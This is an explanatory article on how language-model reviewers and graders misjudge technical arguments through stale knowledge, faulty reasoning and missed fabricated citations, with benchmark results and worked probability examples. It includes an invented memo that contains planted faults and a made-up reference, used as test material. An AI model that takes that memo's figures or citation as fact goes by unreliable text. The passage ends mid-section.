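# How language-model evaluators of technical arguments fail: outdated knowledge, misread reasoning and undetected fabricated citations

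## What a language-model evaluator does with a technical argument

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now review scientific papers, grade mathematical proofs and judge research arguments. A language-model evaluator is a language model asked to judge a text and return a verdict, a score or a list of faults. A technical argument is a text that supports a conclusion with stated evidence, inference steps and cited sources. Examples include a conference paper, a proof and an engineer's one-page memo arguing for a change of procedure.

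Language-model evaluators misjudge technical arguments in at least three ways. They rely on facts that have changed since the model's training, misread the argument's reasoning, or accept references to works that do not exist. These failures look similar to a reader because each produces a fluent review with a wrong verdict, but they have different causes, and different checks catch them.

### What goes in and what comes out

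In the simplest setup, a language-model evaluator receives the text and an instruction to review it. For example, the reviewing agent that *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) ran on conference papers takes a PDF and returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors and a rating. Anything else the evaluator draws on is parametric knowledge, which is what a model retains from training. That knowledge ends around the training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) gives a cutoff of 31 August 2025 for a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026, so the model lacked about six months of published work from the start.

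*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a review system built for AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The system converts each PDF to marked-up text and gives the model both versions. The model then examines the paper in five stages, with separate prompts for its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run Python code to test the mathematics in the evaluations and correctness stages, and search the web for related work in the significance stage. It compiles the findings into a draft, checks the draft for unsubstantiated claims, and revises it into a final review with a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and a list of references. The review contains no score or recommendation.

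A proof grader receives a problem and a candidate proof, and may also receive a reference solution (a proof known to be correct) and a marking scheme that allots points to particular steps. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls grading with both aids the Full setting and grading with neither the Blind setting. In both settings, the grader returns a mark from 0 to 7. In the experiments of *RefGrader* (2025), a reference solution and a marking scheme each improved the grading. But a correct proof may take a different route from the reference, so the grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, instructs the model to map the steps of a different valid method onto equivalent points in the scheme.

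Scores are hard to interpret, even when experts give them. When two experts marked the 48 olympiad solutions that Ospanov and colleagues had prepared, their marks matched on 58% and were within one point of each other on 85%. Scores from models also shift for reasons unrelated to content. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers cosmetically, AI reviewers' ratings rose by 0.45 points. Those reviewers' ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.15 (1 would be perfect agreement) and with one another at 0.49. Agreement between two AI reviewers is therefore weak evidence that either is right. A list of faults is more useful than a score because a reader can check each one.

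### Where evaluators are at work

Conference review is the most visible use. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review at AAAI-26 received at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review, which cost less than a dollar per paper. Elsewhere, reviewers often use language models unofficially. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning completely banned some reviewers from using language models, and that 22.5% of the banned reviewers who answered a later survey admitted to using one anyway. Authors use evaluators too. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) offered authors a week of free access to a Google tool that comments on a paper before submission, and kept the comments out of the review process.

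The share of reviews that machines write is harder to establish. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, ran its EditLens detector on the ICLR 2026 reviews and labelled 15,899 of them fully AI-generated (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). That is 21% of the 75,800 reviews that Baumann and colleagues count in the same data.

A rival detector gives a much lower figure. In a sample of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, EditLens labelled 24% of the reviews fully AI-generated, while the detector introduced in *Sem-Detect* (2026) labelled 5%. Nobody knows the true labels, and the error rates researchers have measured are too small to explain the gap. Pangram's detector mistakes about 3% of human reviews polished by a language model for fully AI-generated ones, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently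 Not Enforceable* (2026). Even if every review at the conference were a polished human one, that error would account for only 3 of the 21 percentage points. Sem-Detect detects only about 65% of AI-generated reviews when both the model and the prompt behind them are new to it, and correcting for this raises its 5% to roughly 8%. Most of the remaining gap arises because the detectors draw the line between heavy polishing and generation in different places, with Sem-Detect classing 61% of the reviews as polished and EditLens 32%. The 21% is therefore one company's estimate and could be much too high, though even at 5%, language models would have written almost 3,800 of the reviews.

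Proof graders are used mainly to evaluate other models. A benchmark that checks only final answers gives full credit to a solution with a gap in its reasoning, and expert marking is expensive. The MathArena grader marks proofs written by language models, an early case of the wider practice of models judging technical work that other models wrote. Biswas and colleagues mention automated research systems that write a paper, critique it and revise it in response. Conferences also receive text written by models. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, reported that Pangram's software had flagged every window of text in 273 of the 969 submissions to its position paper track, though a flagged window may also contain human writing. If the writer and evaluator are the same model or have similar training, they may share a gap in knowledge that nothing else in the process fills.

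### Three questions and an invented memo

An evaluator has to settle three things about a technical argument:

- Are its facts current?
- Does its conclusion follow from them?
- Do its sources exist, and do they support the claims that cite them?

The memo below is invented, including its benchmark, teams and reference. It contains three planted faults, errors that a tester deliberately adds to a text to see whether an evaluator finds them.

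> **Subject: which machine-written proofs still need a human reader**
>
> We should keep a human reader on every graduate-level proof, but replace the human reader with a second automatic pass on undergraduate proofs. Graduate-level work is still beyond current models. None has solved more than 41% of Tessel-300, a set of 300 graduate-level proof problems. For undergraduate proofs, we followed 24 teams over the past year, and the eleven that chose to run a second pass ended with 30% fewer errors per proof than the thirteen that did not. The second pass therefore removes about 30% of errors, and any team that adopts it can expect the same gain. It is also safe, because it will not add to the expected number of errors. "Monotone Error Bounds for Staged Proof Review" (Brandvold and Ishikura, 2023) proves in Lemma 4 that this number cannot rise from one pass to the next if the checker is wrong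 on fewer than one step in ten, and ours is wrong on one in twenty-five.

Suppose a model solved 78% of Tessel-300 two months before the memo went out. The memo's 41% figure is precise and was once true, and caution about graduate-level proofs is a reasonable inference from it. An evaluator therefore can't find the error from the memo alone, however well it follows the argument. It needs the newer result, either from training data recent enough to include it or from a search.

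The figures for the 24 teams, by contrast, may be accurate and up to date, but the conclusion after "therefore" doesn't follow, because a correlation alone doesn't establish a cause. The teams chose whether to run a second pass, and those that did may have been more careful to begin with or had easier proofs. An evaluator can notice this from the paragraph alone, so a model with a very old training cutoff could do it, and searching for newer results would not help.

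Brandvold and Ishikura's paper does not exist, and the memo's assurance that the second pass is safe depends entirely on this fabricated citation. But the step from the lemma to the conclusion is valid, because one in twenty-five is less than one in ten, so an evaluator that checks only the reasoning will accept the paragraph. A search of bibliographic databases can expose the fabrication, and running one requires no understanding of proofs. If the paper did exist, the evaluator would also need its text to check whether the memo describes Lemma 4 correctly. A database entry alone cannot reveal a miscited work, which is a real work cited for a claim it does not support.

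Less clear-cut examples of these faults appeared around ICLR 2026. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes a submission whose reference list had invented titles and a co-author named "Jane Doe", which a reviewer noticed. In another case, authors withdrew a paper after reviews that, by their account, complained of missing experiments that the paper contained. They blamed AI-written reviews, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. Still, the case illustrates how misreading can also lead an evaluator to object to a sound argument.

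The three questions call for different information, so a good record on one is weak evidence about the others. A strong model with search and a code tool will probably beat a weak model with neither on all three, but a single system's performance can still be very uneven. Biswas and colleagues used a language model to plant 783 faults in papers from the previous year's AAAI conference, and a second model judged whether each review had identified the fault. The AAAI-26 system found 76% of the faults in correctness and 45% of those in significance, a category that covers how a paper stands in relation to earlier work. A plain single-prompt reviewer found 61% and 26%. Missing information was not the only reason for the AAAI-26 system's lower score on significance, because its stage with web search had found 53% of those faults and some of them were then left out of the final review.

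This support is indirect, since the five categories do not match the three questions and none is devoted to nonexistent references. A stronger reason to keep the questions apart comes from the memo, where an evaluator can be entirely right about one paragraph using methods that are useless for the next.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Readers' opinions of a review do not establish whether it found the faults in a paper. Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey rated AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors, but also rated them more likely to contain technical errors of their own. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard found that former journal editors preferred AI reviews to human ones in 87% of comparisons. The editors rated the quality of reviews in ten pairs, without a list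 of known errors to check them against.

Agreement with past human scores is not much better as a test, because those scores are themselves subjective and biased, an objection raised in slides on the NeurIPS website. The same slides describe an alternative. For an experiment at a leading machine-learning conference, researchers wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. The experiment yielded 79 reviews. The unaltered version of such a paper can serve as a matched control, since it is nearly identical but lacks the error. If an evaluator raises the same objection to both versions, it has not found the error.

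Four numbers describe the outcome of a test like this. In a made-up example, an evaluator checks 100 references, 10 of which point to works that do not exist.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Genuine references | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of checked items that have the fault (here, 10 of 100). The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the evaluator flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty (8 of 17, or 47%). More than half of the flagged references are therefore genuine, even though the evaluator is right about 89 of the 100.

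Precision depends on the other three numbers. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

If only 2 references in 100 are fabricated, the same evaluator's precision falls to 14%, or about six false alarms for every fabricated reference it catches. ICLR had people check the flags from its automatic reference screening because the screening had a significant false-positive rate.

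Precision and detection rate can also move in opposite directions. When *Sem-Detect*'s detector was tested on reviews from unfamiliar models and prompts, its precision on AI-generated reviews rose from 0.93 to 0.96, but its detection rate fell from 0.91 to 0.65, meaning it missed about a third of the AI-generated reviews.

Experimenters often choose the base rate in their tests. If they plant a fabricated reference in half of the items, the evaluator in the table reaches a precision of 89%, although its detection and false-positive rates are unchanged. Those two rates apply to real submissions only if the planted faults resemble real ones. The precision applies only if real faults are also as common as the planted ones.

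## Evaluators whose knowledge is older than the argument

An evaluator fails through outdated knowledge when its verdict would have been right earlier but is wrong for the date the argument is about. The opening claim of the Tessel-300 memo can cause this failure in three ways, depending on what its author wrote.

An evaluator whose training data ends before the 78% result accepts the memo's figure of 41%, which used to be correct. If the author had written 78% instead, the same evaluator might object that the record is 41% and ask for a correction. If the author had named the new model and cited the paper announcing it, an evaluator that recognizes neither name might report that the model does not exist and that the citation is fabricated.

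An evaluator's detection rate falls when it accepts outdated claims, and its false-positive rate rises when it rejects new claims and real works. A general instruction to be more sceptical will therefore tend to reduce the first error but increase the second. Accepted outdated claims are also harder to notice than wrong objections, which the author can answer with a link if the process allows a reply.

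### Fixed weights and thin recent coverage

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that hold its parametric knowledge, and using the model doesn't change them. Given the same input, an evaluator will therefore judge the memo the same way after the 78% result as before it, apart from random variation. Adding even just today's date to the input would help, because the evaluator could then warn that the 41% may be out of date.

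A model also knows less about papers published shortly before its cutoff. People cite and discuss a paper for years, so one that appeared two months before the cutoff has probably left few traces in the training data. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for tools that check bibliography entries, provides some evidence for this. In its test, GPT-5.4 had to judge without search whether entries for machine-learning papers were real. The model wrongly flagged 22.8% of the genuine papers from 2021–2023, 28.0% of those from 2024 and 56.8% of those from 2025. Its cutoff is the end of August 2025, and four of the large conferences in the sample (AAAI, ICLR, CVPR and ICML) had already taken place that year. Sparse coverage in the training data therefore probably explains part of the jump, though some of the 2025 papers may have appeared after the cutoff.

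Supplying newer information gets around both problems, provided the evaluator uses it. Sometimes its memory wins.

### Judges that overrule the answer key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied this conflict in a simple setting, where a language model marks an answer to a factual question against a reference answer. They took questions from NQ-Open, PopQA and FreshQA, which mostly cover general knowledge, and from SciQ, which covers science, and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, a random swap changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as glaciers instead of volcanoes for a question about what makes up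 Iceland.

For every question, the researchers had GPT-4o write two full-sentence answers, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped reference. A judge saw one reference and one answer at a time and had to mark the answer correct if the two agreed and incorrect otherwise. So an answer naming Bing Russell is correct if the reference is Bing Russell. Half of the pairs agreed, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Human annotators checked the swaps and the labels.

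The thirteen judges were three GPT models from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. In the random-swap experiments, all thirteen scored at least 92% with the original references. The largest drops with swapped references were on SciQ. The table shows SciQ results for five judges, and its last two columns split the swapped-reference score by whether the answer agreed with the reference. "Thinking" marks versions that Alibaba trained to reason at length before answering.

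| Judge (SciQ, random swaps) | Original reference | Swapped reference | Agreeing answers accepted | Conflicting answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

(For the larger thinking model, the last two columns average 84.5% rather than the 85.2% that Lee and colleagues report overall.)

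The last two columns show that GPT-4o rejected most answers of either kind, including 86% of those that agreed with the reference it had been told to use, so its 49.8% does not reflect random guessing. The small thinking model made the opposite mistake by accepting not only answers that agreed with the swapped reference but also most of those that conflicted with it, which were the answers that were actually true.

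The judges' memory is the likely cause, because the problem almost disappeared when the swapped reference was the judge's own wrong answer. The judges could evidently follow the procedure when it didn't contradict their memory. The drop was also larger when the swapped reference named a famous person than an obscure one. Lee and colleagues tried to fix the problem in GPT-4o by changing the prompt. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced its drop on random SciQ swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. They inspected 50 reasoning traces from cases where the step-by-step request had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model explicitly used its own knowledge to overrule the reference.

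The study concludes that the weakness persists as judges gain capacity, but its evidence compares models by number of parameters. On NQ-Open, Qwen-3-30B lost more accuracy than Qwen-3-4B. That is fair evidence that size alone doesn't help models that answer without a long reasoning stage, but it doesn't show that the weakness persists in more capable judges generally. The ordinary and thinking versions of Qwen-3-30B have the same number of parameters, yet the swap lowered accuracy by 49.3 points in the ordinary version and 13.8 in the thinking version. Size seems to have helped the thinking models, since the 4-billion-parameter version lost 40.0 points. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points, and never more than 2.8 on any dataset. These are only three models, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning. Still, the weakness had nearly disappeared in GPT-5, which was released in August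 2025 and was the best judge in the study.

Whether an evaluator should ignore a false reference depends on its job. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge told to mark against a reference should do so even if it remembers a different answer. That seems right for automated scoring, because if the judge silently replaces the answer key with its own, nobody knows what the scores measure. A reviewer of a technical argument has a different job. If it accepted every figure it was given, it would pass the memo's 41% regardless of what it knew, and it is right to reject the claim that Iceland consists of glaciers.

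The swapped references in this experiment were all false, so a judge that relied on its memory was factually correct every time. Outdated knowledge is the opposite case, in which the supplied text corrects the judge's memory. A direct test would give the judge a true reference newer than its training data and check whether the verdict follows it.

The experiment probably also exaggerates how strongly judges resist facts that have changed. A new benchmark record is much more like a plausible swap than like the Bing Russell swap, and plausible swaps did less damage. FreshQA labels its questions by how quickly the answers change, and judges lost the least accuracy on the fast-changing ones. With plausible swaps across all of FreshQA, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 89.6%, a far smaller loss than on SciQ.

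### Real papers that look invented

To test models on unfamiliar works, Kim and colleagues collected 300 genuine bibliography entries from machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025 and added 148 fabricated or altered ones. They compared how often each model wrongly flagged the genuine entries with how often it did so for papers from 2021–2023. The models had no search tool, so they could judge an entry only by its internal consistency and what they had learned in training.

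| Model | Training cutoff | False-positive rate, 2021–2023 papers | False-positive rate, 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | by August 2024 (estimate) | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by August 2025 (estimate) | 12.7% | 12.0% |
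| Claude Opus 4.7 | by October 2025 (estimate) | 7.2% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.1 flagged 56.2% of the genuine papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025. It also caught 95.8% of the fabricated and altered entries, up from 83.7% on the older set, but that gain means little because the model flags most genuine papers too. If 2 references in 100 were fabricated, GPT-5.1 would raise about 39 false alarms for every fabricated reference it caught at these rates, and Opus 4.7 would raise about five.

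A model that fails to recognise a paper has learned something only if it would have recognised a real one. Suppose it remembers a share *r* of the genuine papers from a given year and never "remembers" a fabricated one. Failing to remember an entry then multiplies the odds that the entry is fabricated by

$$\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

If the model recognizes nine in ten genuine papers, the factor is 10, and unfamiliarity is a good reason for suspicion. For papers published after the cutoff, *r* is 0 and the factor is 1, so unfamiliarity is not evidence. Judging by its results, GPT-5.1 seems to treat papers from every year as if *r* were high.

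A later cutoff should help by raising *r* for recent papers, and GPT-5.4 flagged fewer of the 300 genuine papers than GPT-5.1 (41.3% against 75.9%). But the table shows that other factors matter too. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same developer and cutoff, yet Flash flagged more than twice as many recent papers as Pro. Qwen3-235B has a later cutoff than either and did worse than both. Kim and colleagues suspect that differences in training matter, such as whether a model was trained to answer "I don't know".

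Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 may have steady results because they handle unfamiliar papers with the right amount of caution, or because the papers were in their training data. The genuine entries come from DBLP, a public database of computer-science publications that a training set could easily include. Judging by the estimated cutoffs, many of the papers also appeared before these models' training data ended. Much of this "recent" set may therefore not test Sonnet and Opus on knowledge beyond their cutoffs.

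The researchers tried to separate the explanations with a recall test on 150 of the genuine papers. They gave each model only the title and year, asked for the authors and venue, and counted a paper as recalled if the list of surnames overlapped the true list by at least half. GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers and flagged 92% of them in the usual test. Opus 4.7 recalled 29%. It accepted 91% of the papers it recalled and 84% of those it didn't, which suggests it wasn't relying mainly on memory. Sonnet 4.6 recalled 10% and accepted 87% of those. It accepted 50% of the papers it couldn't recall and answered "uncertain" on about a quarter of them.

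The result for Opus is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out memorization. Recognising a title is easier than listing the authors, so a model may remember a paper too faintly to list its authors but well enough for the entry to look genuine. Kim and colleagues treat the recall test as a lower bound on memorization. Ruling out memorization would require testing the models on genuine papers that they certainly never saw.

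The same two models' false-positive rates also rose when the researchers repeated the 2021–2023 test in September 2026, four months after the first run and with the same prompt and settings. The rate went from 12.7% to 16.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 7.2% to 15.4% for Opus 4.7, so something in the systems behind those names had changed. Both increases are larger than the difference between old and recent papers in the May run, so "held steady" describes only the May results. This drift is much too small to explain the gap between these models and GPT-5.1.

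All these figures come from showing models isolated bibliography entries and asking whether each one is real. A reviewer reading a whole paper also sees the surrounding discussion and may not question the references. The rates therefore show how some models behave when the question comes up, but they don't measure how often a full review would call a real work nonexistent.

### What a reminder about the cutoff changes

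A simple remedy would be to remind the evaluator that its training data has a cutoff. Kim and colleagues did this in a short note added to their prompt, where they also told the model to answer "uncertain" if the citation might be newer than that data or if it could not confidently recall the paper. They compared four models with and without the note.

With the note, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate on the recent papers fell from 75.9% to 0%, but it abstained on 94.4% of them, so that rate covers only about 25 of the 448 entries. It also abstained on 52.7% of a sample from 2021–2023, up from almost none without the note. Qwen3-235B abstained on 99.8% of the recent entries and 95.3% of the older ones, which makes it useless as a checker. The note had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still flagged 47.0% of the genuine recent papers on which it gave a verdict.

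Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the intended result. It abstained on 48.9% of the recent entries but only 8.7% of the older ones, and its false-positive rate on the recent papers it still judged fell from 18.6% to 9.7%. (The 18.6% comes from a July run, and is another sign of how much these figures drift.)

Such a note could do little more than make a model abstain. It adds no information about any paper, so it can't help a model distinguish new papers from invented ones. The wording may also have encouraged abstention on old papers, because the instruction was to answer "uncertain" whenever the model couldn't recall a paper, whatever its date. The note also gave no dates, so each model had to infer its own knowledge cutoff. Stating the cutoff and today's date might have made abstention more selective, at least in models that can use that information.

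Abstaining is still better than wrongly calling a citation fabricated. If a pipeline looks up uncertain entries in a database, a model that abstains on half of the recent papers and few of the older ones reduces the number of searches. If the model abstains on everything, the pipeline has to look up every entry.

### Preferring the newest version when an older one applies

An evaluator can also err by applying knowledge that is newer than the argument. Suppose the memo had explained why the team kept its human readers last year, when 41% was still the best result. An objection that a model has since reached 78% would be true but irrelevant. The evaluator has to judge the argument by what was true at the time it is about.

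The best evidence for this opposite error comes from law, where amendments have exact dates and courts generally apply the rules in force when the relevant events happened. The studies test models that answer legal questions, not evaluators that judge someone else's answer, so they can show that a model tends to apply the newest version of a rule, but not how often that tendency makes a review wrong.

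*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TALD-Bench, a benchmark built from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but many later cases concerned earlier events and still fell under the old law. Such cases make up half of the benchmark. A model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the legal provisions that applied, in the right version. Its score was the number of provisions it got right divided by the number that the model, the court or both had selected.

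Tested in their reasoning modes on samples from the benchmark, all nine models scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors, weighted by the number of laws a case required, were citations of the Civil Code where an older statute governed. Ignorance of the old law doesn't explain this well. When Huang and colleagues showed the models the text of a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on questions about the rules for deciding which version applies, though there were only 16 such questions.

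More reasoning helped only some of the models. GPT-5.4 improved from 2.1% on old-law cases without reasoning to 23.7% at high effort, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 1.4% and 2.6% at every setting. The smaller Qwen3-30B did better without its thinking mode (29.2%) than with it (2.0%). A brief hint to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively helped more, raising GPT-5.4's high-effort score to 41.6% and Opus 4.6's to between 10% and 13%, even though it gave neither the answer nor a rule for finding it. The models seem to have had much of the information they needed but rarely checked which version of the law applied. Even with the hint, most models scored below 50% on this measure.

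*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested for errors in both directions with 312 questions about German statutes. The answers to 115 of them depended on amendments made after the tested models' cutoff. One concerns a tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter in January 2025, but a model that relies only on the earlier rule will call it invalid.

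Without search, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40.0% of these questions but got the legal reasoning fully right on none. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would do about as well or better. GPT-5.1 never used the option to say that it lacked the information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times, which partly explains its lower score of 24.3%.

The other 197 questions required an older version of the law, and accuracy on them varied greatly with how the model obtained the text. On the 113 that depended on a single provision, GPT-5.2 reached the right conclusion in 49.6% of cases from memory, 46.9% with web search, and 72.6% when the researchers' own system retrieved only provisions in force on the date of the events. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 35.4% to 63.7% with web search, and to about 80% with retrieval filtered by date. With web search, models scored 0.20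 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on questions about events after October 2014 than on questions about earlier events, probably because search engines favour current versions of a statute. A search tool can therefore lead an evaluator to judge a historical argument by the current law.

Without web search, the advantage for more recent events was small and not statistically significant. Prior and colleagues describe their evidence for a built-in preference in the models as mixed. This evidence is weaker than the Chinese result, but the two studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues directly compared cases under old and new law and required the model to name the version of the law. The German study compared older and more recent events, all governed by superseded provisions, and a model could reach the right conclusion by luck.

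In a third legal study, *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions and asked which earlier cases each one had overruled. GPT-5 answered correctly for 82% of decisions from 1954 onwards but only 35% of those from 1810 to 1881. This is weak evidence of a preference for recent law, because the earliest group contains just 17 case pairs and nineteenth-century legal prose may be harder to follow. It does suggest that models handle older material less accurately than newer material even when they are given the right document.

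The German study did include one evaluator, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored each answer against a reference answer. Prior and colleagues compared 192 of its scores with a legal expert's. The scores correlated at 0.85, and agreement was highest on questions about recent amendments. The reference answers to those questions were true and explained which version of the law applied, whereas the swapped references that misled GPT-4o were false and gave no reasons. An evaluator may be more likely to follow a newer source that explains what changed and when, although the study didn't measure how often Gemini's own knowledge conflicted with the reference.

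## Checking whether a claim or source is still current

An evaluator can follow a newer source only if something puts that source in front of it. The date check does this in four steps:

1. List the claims in the argument that could have changed since their source appeared.
2. Give each claim an "as of" date, the date on which it has to be true for the argument to work.
3. Look up the latest state of the matter up to that date, and note when the record itself was last updated.
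4. Compare the two. If they differ, decide whether the conclusion still holds.

In the Tessel-300 memo, the claims to check are the 41% record and the statement that graduate-level proofs are still beyond current models. The error counts from the 24 teams don't need checking, because new events can't change last year's measurements. Both claims should be current as of the memo's date, though in a passage explaining why the team kept its human readers last year, the relevant date would be last year's. The lookup then finds the 78% result. The last step is to check whether this result affects the memo's conclusion. A rise from 41% to 43% would only make the memo's figure wrong, whereas 78% also undermines the conclusion.

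Different claims need different records, and any of these records can be incomplete.

| Claim | Record to check | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A standard is in force | The publisher's index of replacements | Lists compiled from the index may omit links |
| A law reads as quoted | The official consolidated text | Recent amendments may not be in it yet |
| A cited paper still stands | Retraction databases | A journal may withdraw a paper without reporting it |
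| A preprint still reports the same result | The server's version history | Authors may not have uploaded their corrections |
| A benchmark record still holds | The benchmark's results page | The maintainers may not have tested the newest models |

### Internet standards with half the links deleted

A program can look up each cited document in a record of replacements and show its status to the evaluator. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when that record has gaps. They used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards and related guidance. They drew 48 replacements from the publisher's index, which lists which RFC replaced which, and used the index as the answer key.

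One test concerns RFC 6312, "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment", published in July 2011. RFC 6342, which has the same title, replaced it a month later. The question is which document specifies this subject as of 1 October 2026, and the supplied answer, "RFC 6312", is a planted fault. A date control keeps that answer but changes the date in the question to one before RFC 6342 existed, which makes the answer correct. Another control keeps the 2026 date and gives RFC 6342 as the answer.

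Date controls show whether an evaluator flags documents just because they are old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 faults but also 43 of the 48 date controls, so its high detection rate is little evidence that it can recognize faults.

The last type of item, a decoy, has to use a different pair of documents, in which the newer RFC updates the older one without replacing it. For example, RFC 8210 updates RFC 6810, which describes a protocol for sending security data to routers. RFC 6810 is still in force, so an answer citing it is correct according to the index. All four judges in the main experiment flagged such an answer anyway. That may be defensible, because RFC 8210 introduces a new version of the protocol, which a reader might prefer.

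The judges saw the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts stating that one document had replaced the other. In some runs the judges also saw a line giving the cited document's status. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave this replacement as its reason.

With a correct status line, every judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup without a language model would catch all 48, so this result reveals little about the judges. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacement links from the record, so the status line wrongly read "in force" for those 24 documents. The table shows how many of the 24 faults each judge caught and how many of the 48 decoys it flagged. The "warning" columns are from runs in which the prompt included a warning that the record omitted some replacements.

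| Judge | Faults caught: texts only | Faults caught: "in force" line | Faults caught: line and warning | Decoys flagged: texts only | Decoys flagged: "in force" line | Decoys flagged: line and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

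The judges were still given both documents, and the line didn't help any judge catch a replaced RFC it had otherwise missed. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge raised no objection at all. Two of the newer RFCs name the one they replace in their titles (one is "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic"), and Gemini missed both cases when the line read "in force". Every judge also caught fewer replaced RFCs when the researchers deleted a second random set of 24 links, 12 of which were also in the first set.

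"In force" is a false statement about a replaced document, so the researchers also tried "no replacement recorded", which is true. The change helped little. Gemini caught 6 of the 24, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude 11 and Gemma none. A true but incomplete record was enough to make Gemini and GPT-5.5 miss most of what they had caught from the texts.

The warning worked much better for three of the judges, as did presenting the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger. The gains are statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude's gains are not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it had lost only eight catches to begin with.

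The warning brought back false alarms as well as catches. The status line was correct for every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts would have had no reason to flag more decoys after the warning. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude seem to have gone back to relying on the texts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the mix of documents under review. At these rates, the warning gives GPT-5.5 equal numbers of new false alarms and new catches when there are 3.5 decoy-like citations for every replaced document missing from the record. For Gemini, the ratio is 7 to 1.

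The judges may have passed faults without comment partly because the reply format gave them no way to report a conflict between the record and the texts. When the researchers added that option, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, so it could often detect that something was wrong. The other judges each used it three times or fewer.

The differences between judges are uncertain because these results come from one collection, 36 distinct deleted links and one wording for each way of presenting the record. The judges saw only abstracts, and a replacing RFC usually repeats much of its predecessor's abstract, which makes replacements unusually easy to spot. On the 15 replacements with a clearly different title, GPT-5.5 caught 13 from the texts, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. Evaluators may do worse on contract amendments, which can look nothing like the contracts they change. The researchers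 also deleted links at random, whereas real gaps probably cluster among recent changes, which a model is also least likely to remember.

### Which source a model follows

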